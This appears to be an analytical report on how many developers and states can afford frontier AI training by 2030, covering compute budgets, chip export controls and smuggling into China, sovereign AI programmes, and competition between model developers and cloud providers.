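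The market then grew much faster than the 5% a year that Thompson and Spanuth had recorded. Worldwide chip sales were $343 billion in 2016, and Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* expected $975 billion in 2026. That is growth of 11% a year, the same rate at which Thompson and Spanuth found factory costs had been rising. Some of the growth in sales came from a memory shortage that raised prices, according to TechInsights' *Chip Observer*, so sales of logic chips may have grown less. The number of leading-edge manufacturers has stayed at three since 2018, but TSMC's lead over the other two has widened. Rapid growth in AI revenue could likewise keep several frontier developers in business while most of the money goes to one of them.

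## How many developers could afford frontier training by 2030

Simple projections put the number of developers that could afford a frontier training run in 2030 between zero and five. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear what share of its computing budget a developer would spend on a single run.

Such a projection takes four steps: extrapolate the cost of the largest run, estimate what each developer will spend on compute that year, choose the share of the budget that one run may take, and count the developers for which

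share × yearly compute budget ≥ cost of the run

Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027. If the cost then grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the long-run rate, it reaches about $14 billion at the start of 2030. At the faster recent rate of 3.5 times a year, it reaches $43 billion. Starting from $3 billion would triple both results. A higher starting cost is quite possible, because $1 billion is 2% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

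### What developers spend on compute

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, is a firmer basis for estimating one frontier developer's budget than the leaks and press reports outsiders used to rely on.

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. That figure probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add a quarter to OpenAI's computing power.

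A $14 billion training run would take 28% of OpenAI's current budget and 35% of Anthropic's. A $43 billion run would take most of OpenAI's budget and exceed Anthropic's.

Developers seem to put much less than that into final runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion and free access at most $0.64 billion. That left at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The figures in Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* give a similar share, about 60%, for 2025.

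Denain and Wu estimated that final runs take 10% to 23% of research compute at other developers. If the same is true of Anthropic, final runs take about 6% to 15% of its total compute budget, or $2.5 billion to $6 billion a year at the current rate. That spending covers several models, so the largest run gets only part of it.

### How the count depends on the share

Budgets will probably be much larger by 2030. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. This total is hard to convert into a yearly budget because the compute commitments extend to 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Press reports also value the compute deals in the original filing differently, from up to $567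 billion in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, to roughly $800 billion in Tom's Hardware. However, Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. That is about 2.5 times what Anthropic spends on compute now.

OpenAI's plans are on a similar scale. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company has a capital plan of around $600 billion. For illustration, spreading this evenly over five years would mean $120 billion a year.

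If every leading developer's budget grew by a factor of 2.5 between 2026 and 2030, OpenAI would spend $125 billion a year and Anthropic $100 billion. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI don't publish comparable figures, but scaling OpenAI's $125 billion in proportion to the computing power each company used at the end of 2025 gives $114 billion for Google DeepMind, $72 billion for Meta and $45 billion for SpaceXAI. These three figures are little better than guesses, since companies pay different prices for chips and their budgets have not grown equally since then.

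| Share of budget for one run | Budget needed for a $14 billion run | Developers that have it | Budget needed for a $43 billion run | Developers that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $140 billion | 0 | $430 billion | 0 |
| 15% | $93 billion | 3 | $287 billion | 0 |
| 25% | $56 billion | 4 | $172 billion | 0 |
| 50% | $28 billion | 5 | $86 billion | 3 |

The count leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which could probably pay if they wanted to.

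The leaders' budgets determine how large the largest training run can be, so its cost isn't really independent of those budgets. If the count is zero because no budget can cover a $43 billion run, the cost will have grown more slowly than the trend, and whoever pays for the largest run will still be at the frontier.

Comparing developers with each other is therefore more informative. If OpenAI put 10% of its $125 billion budget into one run, that run would cost $12.5 billion. Google DeepMind could match that with 11% of its budget, Anthropic with 12.5%, Meta with 17% and SpaceXAI with 28%. SpaceXAI could afford the run, but it would have less left for experiments and customers.

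If developers can spend at most half their budget on one run, a rival needs a budget of at least $25 billion a year, a fifth of OpenAI's, to match the leader's run. That is more than twice the combined AI revenue of the six leading Chinese developers in September 2026. If every budget doubled, the leader's run would cost twice as much and the same companies could match it. So the number of developers that can afford frontier training depends more on how unequal their budgets are than on how much a run costs.

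The budgets could turn out much larger than this. Epoch AI expects the leaders' revenue growth to slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50% and later to 20% or 30%, but it gives no dates. If each of these four rates lasted a year, with the last at 25%, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would rise from $105 billion in August 2026 to about $1.2 trillion four years later. Anthropic's compute bill was 59% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that ratio, the two companies would spend about $700 billion a year on compute, and if they split it equally, each could pay for a $35 billion run with a tenth of its budget. That growth would be extraordinary for companies already this large, but it requires only that the current rate slow steadily.

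### Published projections

In *What will AI look like in 2030?* (September 2025), Epoch AI expected AI investments to reach hundreds of billions of dollars and require gigawatts of power if scaling continued to 2030. The hardware for a single run could cost that much, because a 90-day run uses up about 8% of its hardware's value. At that rate, a $14 billion run would need hardware worth about $180 billion, and a $43 billion run about $540 billion.

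According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $180 billion pays for nearly five gigawatts and $540 billion for about 14. OpenAI forecast that its data centres would total a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The more expensive run would therefore occupy roughly all the capacity OpenAI expects to have that year for three months, or half of it for six months.

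*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models, rather than developers, would be subject to rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes as in 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total.

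| Models counted | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, per year | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises faster each year, while the number near the largest run stays at about 14 to 16. The second count is the relevant one for the frontier, and it does not suggest that fewer models will reach it. But one developer can release several of those models, and the count includes models trained with only a tenth of the largest run's compute.

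The forecast also depends on what share of a year's total training compute goes into the largest run, which Kumar and Manning had to assume, much like the budget share above. If that run takes half, at most two developers can train at its scale, but if it takes 5%, as many as twenty could. Past shares don't settle which value to use, since GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the training compute in their data for 2020, while Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, accounted for 15%.

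Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scales, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. But Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft a year before Kumar and Manning published. They also assumed that 30% to 40% of AI compute trains released models, which looks high compared with Denain and Wu's estimates. A lower share would mean fewer models above the fixed thresholds, but it would not change the number of models near the size of the largest run, because all the runs would shrink together.

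A much more detailed scenario comes from Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, starts with a frontier run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and assumes that training compute grows 2.5 times a year. Each operation becomes 25% cheaper every year in the base case, so

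cost in 2030 = $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)^4 ≈ $18 billion

In the other case, a shortage of memory chips lasts until 2030 and the cost per operation falls by only 10% a year. The run then costs $38 billion.

These figures are close to the $14 billion and $43 billion above, but the match is only weak confirmation because Matsuoka starts from a higher cost and assumes slower growth, by a factor of 1.9 or 2.25 a year. Matsuoka assumes that compute grows at half the fivefold rate that Epoch AI has measured for language models since 2020. At the fivefold rate, the base case would come to nearly $300 billion. Matsuoka chose the growth rates and offers them for others to adjust, so the scenario is mainly useful for showing how much the result depends on them.

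Matsuoka also expects newcomers to have higher costs than established companies, whose older chips are already paid for and cheap to run. In 2026, a newcomer's full cost per unit of memory bandwidth, which largely determines the cost of answering customers' queries, was 3.2 times an established owner's running cost. Matsuoka projects that the ratio will fall to 1.9 in 2027 and then rise again to three or more. The ratio leaves out the purchase price of the older chips, so it overstates the difference in lifetime costs. But it is relevant in a price war, when an established owner can charge less than a newcomer needs to recover its investment. A newcomer that earns little from customers has less to spend on training.

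### When the leaders run out of chips to take from others

All these extrapolations assume that the leading developers can keep buying more compute at roughly the recent pace. Josh You of Epoch AI argues that part of that growth can't last, because it has come from taking a larger share of the world's chips.

You's illustration starts with two leading developers that use 20% of the world's AI compute between them. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year:

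share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% just before the end of the fifth year. Soon after that, the two can grow only as fast as the world total.

With more developers, the limit comes sooner. The five largest American frontier developers used between 38% and 47% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If all five grew at the faster rate, they would be using all the compute in operation between mid-2028 and mid-2029. They won't actually use all of it, since other users would pay to keep some chips, and SpaceXAI has been renting out its own. Still, the limit could arrive before 2030.

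Continued growth would then require the whole industry to build faster. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI (what companies pay for chips and data centres) to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. You calculates that once the leaders have no more share to gain, fourfold growth in computing power would require this spending to more than double every year, even as chips improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. You thinks that would be possible only if AI had already started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

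Progress would continue under a slower build-up, because chips would keep improving, flat spending would still add to the stock of chips for years, and researchers can find better methods with the compute they have. But the higher projections for the cost of a training run would be hard to reach. If developers' budgets grow 70% a year from 2027 to 2030, the recent rate for hyperscalers' capital spending, they will end up 4.9 times as large. For the cost of a run to rise from $1 billion to $14 billion over the same period, its share of the budget would have to nearly triple. For it to reach $43 billion, the share would have to rise almost ninefold.

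The effect on the number of developers is less obvious. Slower growth at the top makes it easier for a follower with a steadily growing budget to keep up, but a rival can't rent chips that the leaders have already reserved. In You's illustration, the computing power left for everyone else still grows around 50-fold in five years, while the two leaders' grows 1,000-fold. Smaller developers could then train far larger models than they do today and still be much further behind the leaders in compute than they are now.

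### Who pays for the build-up

The hyperscalers paid for most of the expansion with cash from their operations. In June 2026, however, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance frontier compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Campbell Hutcheson, 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the $50 billion expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. It concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

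Companies other than Anthropic borrowed most of this money. One company, set up for the purpose, raised $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can have the chips sold if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits when customers install these chips, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Separate companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres, and Google promised to cover some of the rent if the tenant, Fluidstack, can't pay.

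The interest rates give an idea of what such a guarantee is worth. Lenders accepted 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee. Paying the higher rate on the $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year. That figure overstates the guarantee's value, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. For the number of developers, it matters more that Broadcom and Google had a commercial reason to support a customer as large as Anthropic. They would have much less reason to guarantee $30 billion for a start-up with few customers.

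Broadcom and the lenders intend to repeat the arrangement for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, covering more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At a similar price per gigawatt, that would require roughly $700 billion. One deal for a fast-growing company is weak evidence that lenders will supply that much.

Share sales are the other large source of money. SpaceX raised $86 billion in June 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported that Anthropic's offering could raise as much as $100 billion. OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It could therefore pay for a $14 billion run several times over without selling any shares.

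Lease payments and chip contracts last for years, though, and revenue must eventually cover them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If compute continued to take 59% of revenue, paying $103 billion a year for the five largest deals would require annual revenue of about $175 billion. Revenue in the third quarter was running at an annual rate of $68 billion.

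Anthropic would get there in less than a year at its third-quarter revenue growth rate of 47%. But growth was down from 144% in the second quarter, and Understanding AI says demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and its other products may be nearing saturation. The company also returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million, partly because it had bought $5 billion of computing power on expensive short-term contracts, which it expects to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the five deals alone would cost one and a half times as much as the company brings in.

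## Which states can reach the frontier

A government doesn't need to earn back the cost of a training run, so some states could keep funding runs after private lenders stop. Any large economy could find $14 billion for a final training run in 2030, but the hardware is a bigger obstacle. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power. A state that can afford such a system also needs a supplier that can legally sell it the chips.

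### How computing power divides between countries

The same study found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* more recently estimated, from customs records and domestic production, that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18% or so is in the rest of the world, though American companies own some of it.

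Frontier training is even more concentrated. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database and finds that the two countries account for nearly all of it. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead the ECI since 2023 has been American, although Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months.

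### Why China can't simply buy more chips

King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a Chinese state venture fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and quantum computing. But American private investment is still about 12 times as large as China's. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted which chips Chinese companies may buy, so their money buys less computing power.

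The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, gives an idea of how much less. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. That is roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In the largest alleged smuggling case, servers with unrestricted chips cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the maker's price. Even if smugglers charged twice that, the same processing power would cost less than half as much as it does with H20s. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it better at answering queries than its processing power suggests, but it helps explain why smuggling is profitable.

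Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two methods. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for undetected cases and for chips that never reached China. Its median was 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, and its median was 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%.

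Trade statistics offer a partial check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and it covers only trade with Malaysia.

The median estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, which implies a national total of around 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone was using at the time. China's chips are also scattered among many owners. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, far too few for a frontier run. But Chinese companies can usually rent chips abroad legally, and these estimates leave that out.

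China also limits imports. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted them. The United States approved sales of the more powerful H200 that December, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that shipments had stalled while China promoted domestic chips. By then, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

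### How far Chinese chips can close the gap

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is more than the median estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, but less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

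The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories make enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. Huawei's other chips rely on slower memory, old stocks of Samsung's memory or smuggled parts. If Huawei had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's 2028 supply would raise that share to about 11%.

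These limits affect training models more than serving them to customers. If Huawei's next chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it will provide less than a third as much processing power per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also expects the gap to widen. Even on generous assumptions about production, it puts Huawei's output of computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China and expects its AI chips to be free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028. Its evidence includes $4.73 billion of Huawei AI chip revenue in the last quarter of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the $7.5 billion Tom's Hardware gives for the whole year. The two forecasts also predict different things, since China could stop needing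 foreign parts and still make far fewer chips than Nvidia.

Forecasts for the 2030s are much less certain. A commenter on the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States after 2030, partly because China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography by then. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines are unlikely before 2030.

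### What other governments are building

*Sovereign by necessity?* argues that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building a current frontier model independently. It also argues that the cost of a given capability falls so quickly that a determined state can always build a model as capable as the previous year's frontier.

A government may trail the frontier by slightly more than a year. Suppose it spends $500 million a year on research compute and puts 12% to 23% of that into one final run, the shares that Denain and Wu estimated for Z.ai and MiniMax. It could afford a run of $60 million to $115 million. If the frontier run costs $1 billion and the cost of matching it falls 8.4-fold a year, the government's model arrives 12 to 16 months later. If the cost falls only threefold a year, the delay is two to two and a half years. In either case, the government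 needs a team as good as Z.ai's or MiniMax's.

Several programmes are much larger than that, at least on paper.

| Programme | Announced money | Planned or existing scale |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Campus of 5 gigawatts |
| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | More than $100 billion planned | 2.2 gigawatts of data centres |
| European Union (InvestAI) | Target of €200 billion | Four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each |
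| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public compute | Isambard-AI supercomputer, about 5 megawatts |

The Emirati figure is about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, although much of it may have gone into other companies' projects. At full size, the campus would have enough power for the $14 billion run. But to get the American chips, the Emirates had to accept American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

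Washington can change its terms quickly. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, to about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). That is half the number planned for one European gigafactory. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect, but kept the legal power to impose a similar one.

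The five European gigafactories together would have about 500,000 chips, fewer than the 550,000 at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. *Sovereign by necessity?* also points out that European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry. This has a limited effect on development cost, because energy made up at most 6% of the total in Cottier and colleagues' estimates.

Keeping pace is probably a bigger problem. The UK plans to expand its public compute twentyfold by 2030 and achieved the first tenfold increase within a year. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it would grow nearly 100-fold in five years. A frontier training cluster already draws 25 to 35 times as much power as the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

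Mistral is the private European developer closest to the frontier. Its Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on the ECI in May 2025, 12 points below OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, and 4 points below DeepSeek's R1, released in January. Mistral doesn't seem to have caught up since. In April 2026, all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models in a CNAS index came from the United States or China.

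### Pooling money, staff and chips

If one country's budget is too small, several could share the cost, as European governments did to build CERN's particle accelerators. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The partnership would buy next-generation chips, because companies would already have ordered the current ones, and train a frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, it would build a larger cluster every year or two. Governments could eventually reserve the newest chips for the partnership, so that private developers would have to join it or use older chips.

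Allies could afford to contribute. If the United States paid half of a $200 billion system and ten allies split the rest equally, each would pay $10 billion. But the United States may not need their money, because companies may be able to pay for such systems themselves. Belfield wrote that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a cluster and a training run would be "betting the company", but two years later Anthropic alone had committed to spend $895 billion.

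The chip supply chain is a better reason to include allies. It depends on TSMC in Taiwan, on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, and on companies in South Korea and Japan. But reserving new chips for the partnership would take them away from American companies that are already planning to use them.

Staffing could be difficult too. To protect the models from foreign spies, the partnership might require security clearances, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms without personal devices. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. Until the partnership absorbed the private developers, researchers who disliked the rules could earn millions working for them instead.

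Governments would also have to decide quickly, because at the recent growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a frontier run would rise about twelvefold during two years of negotiation. Belfield suggests that the US government make the decisions after consulting its allies, which would avoid deadlock but leave the allies with little control over what they had paid for. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield admits is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield ranks an allied project above private and national ones for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility.

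Allies could also build a project without the United States. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. That is €14 billion to €20 billion a year, less than half of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Belfield considers an independent project a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American military protection, but thinks the possibility could help allies negotiate a place in an American project.

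### Securing access instead

Most states may not need to train a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that they spend instead on running, adapting and testing models that others have trained. Domestic infrastructure for sensitive government work would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

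The weakness of this approach became obvious on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International customers regained access to Fable on 1 July. American developers have a strong reason to keep selling abroad, where they earn a growing share of their revenue, but that didn't protect their customers from a government order.

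A state can prepare for another cut-off by storing the weights of an open model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. At Epoch AI's figure of $40,000 per B300 chip, 64 would cost about $2.6 million, excluding servers and networking. K3 would be weaker than frontier models for some purposes. In a simulated attack on a company network, British and American government testers found that K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary customers, who use those models with safeguards on.

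Governments can also negotiate for advance warning, published criteria and exemptions for allies. The Netherlands and Taiwan have something to offer because American developers depend on ASML and TSMC. Most countries have no comparable supplier and would have to bargain as a group. Even close allies may not trust the promises they get. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis.

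## What a small number of developers means for prices and competition

A seller with few competitors can usually charge more and has less reason to improve its product. Frontier AI has few developers, yet prices have fallen and models have kept getting better. A quality-adjusted price index for language models in the OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year.

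But the index measures the price per token, and an AI agent uses far more tokens per task than a chatbot. After an 80% fall in that price, a task that takes five times as many tokens costs the same as before, and one that takes 50 times as many costs ten times as much. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may therefore be rising, especially for companies that use agents on a large scale. The expense may still be worthwhile if the agent does work that no chatbot could.

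The number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. The OECD also found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price grew from two to eight in three years. Not all eight are frontier developers, because a cheap model of middling quality can qualify. Few models remain the best at their price for more than a few months.

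Prices can fall even when competition is weak. Better chips and methods make models cheaper to run, and even a monopolist would usually pass on some of the saving to sell more. Profit margins are better evidence of how strong competition is. Rhodium estimates Anthropic's gross margin at 65%, which would mean the company charges almost three times the direct cost of serving its customers. That is a high markup for a competitive market, although it also has to pay for research.

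Customers have alternatives. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of tokens used, up from 23% a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta, both major customers of Anthropic, have cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own products.

### Cloud companies as suppliers, investors and rivals

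The risks are greater in the markets that developers depend on. In 2023, three companies had 74% of the world's cloud market, according to figures the OECD cites. Those companies rent computing power to AI developers, invest in them and sell competing models.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined deals that exchange cloud computing for shares in AI developers in a January 2025 staff report. According to the summary in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026), these deals tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace, and make it harder for new cloud providers and independent developers to compete. The OECD cites a 2024 review of foundation models by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority in support of a similar concern, that competition can erode gradually when a few companies control inputs everyone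 else needs.

A cloud company that invests in an AI developer gets much of the money back as cloud spending, and it also gains if its shares in the developer rise in value. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A smaller cloud company that can't invest billions has little chance of winning such a developer as a customer.

Sharma's claim that these deals create only the appearance of competition seems too strong. Google has invested in Anthropic, whose models compete directly with Gemini and have often beaten it. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from several suppliers, which makes it less dependent on any one, though it can't easily leave them. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece, counts $657 billion of infrastructure deals in Anthropic's filing and says the company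 must pay $498 billion of that even if it never uses the capacity.

### When a developer competes with its customers

Many software companies build products on rented frontier models. Ramzanali and Wheeler's main concern in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) is that the developers of those models now sell similar products themselves. Anthropic, for example, supplies Claude to companies that make coding agents and also sells Claude Code.

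Suppose a start-up charges $20 a month for a coding agent and pays a model's developer $12 of that for access, which costs the developer $4 to provide. If the developer launches its own agent at $12, the start-up can't match the price without giving up its whole margin. The developer earns $8 a month from each user either way. Customers benefit from the lower price at first but may lose out later if independent companies stop building new products.

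A developer can also refuse to supply a competitor. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up, from Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a rival. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google instead paid $2.4 billion for Windsurf's assets and staff, according to Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026).

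### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor let programmers choose among models from several developers. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy the company behind it for $60 billion in shares. The two companies were already training a model together. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. Shah and Kalia (2026) report that the contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

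OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused X, formerly Twitter, of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the social network. It also cited an admission about distillation that Musk made under oath earlier in the year. Developers have good reason to worry about distillation, since it helps rivals catch up.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it sells its own coding agent, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. Cursor would also lose its contractual right to future models, including GPT-6 Astra. But programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, or through clouds such as Microsoft's and Amazon's. If OpenAI had wanted only to damage Cursor,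 it would probably have tried to block those routes too.

The immediate harm to Cursor looked small. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of the product's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Having even three or four good suppliers protects a company like Cursor, which could have been ruined by losing a sole supplier. But Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Other companies that build on a frontier model now have reason to doubt that they can rely on it, particularly if they might one day sell themselves to one of the model developer's competitors.

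### Whether some market power helps innovation

Goldstein and Salib think governments should do nothing about market power in AI for now, even if it exists. They expect followers to keep prices down by imitating the leading developers cheaply. They also doubt that the largest developer will pull ahead by collecting the most user data, because reinforcement learning depends more on well-designed practice tasks.

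Goldstein and Salib then argue that a little market power can be useful. A company with few competitors charges more, so some people who would have paid enough to cover the cost of providing its product go without. But the prospect of higher profits gives companies a reason to develop something better. Patents work on this principle, by giving inventors a temporary monopoly. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on how new products replace old ones.

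Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $600 million a month until competitors match it. With a six-month lead, it earns $3.6 billion and is worth building. If a regulator caps prices so that it earns only $400 million a month, it brings in $2.4 billion over the same period. The developer would then do better not to build it, and customers would go without the model instead of getting it at a lower price.

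In the same example, the model would earn only $2.4 billion if followers caught up in four months. The imitation that Goldstein and Salib rely on to prevent monopoly therefore reduces the reward for innovation. Their argument holds only if leads are long enough to pay for research but too short to shut others out, and nobody knows how long that is.

A secure monopolist can also have less reason to innovate than a challenger. If it earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $12 billion from a better one, the improvement is worth only $2 billion a year. A newcomer that took the whole market with that better model would gain $12 billion. This loosely fits the history of the frontier, where new leading models came out much faster once competitors had caught up with GPT-4.

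Studies of mergers offer some evidence that larger companies can help improve and spread technology. AEI, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, cites research in which mergers among hard-drive makers and among cloud companies often coincided with more research spending or better products. Other studies found that technologies became more widely used after a large company bought them. But large companies tend to buy promising technologies, which might have spread anyway.

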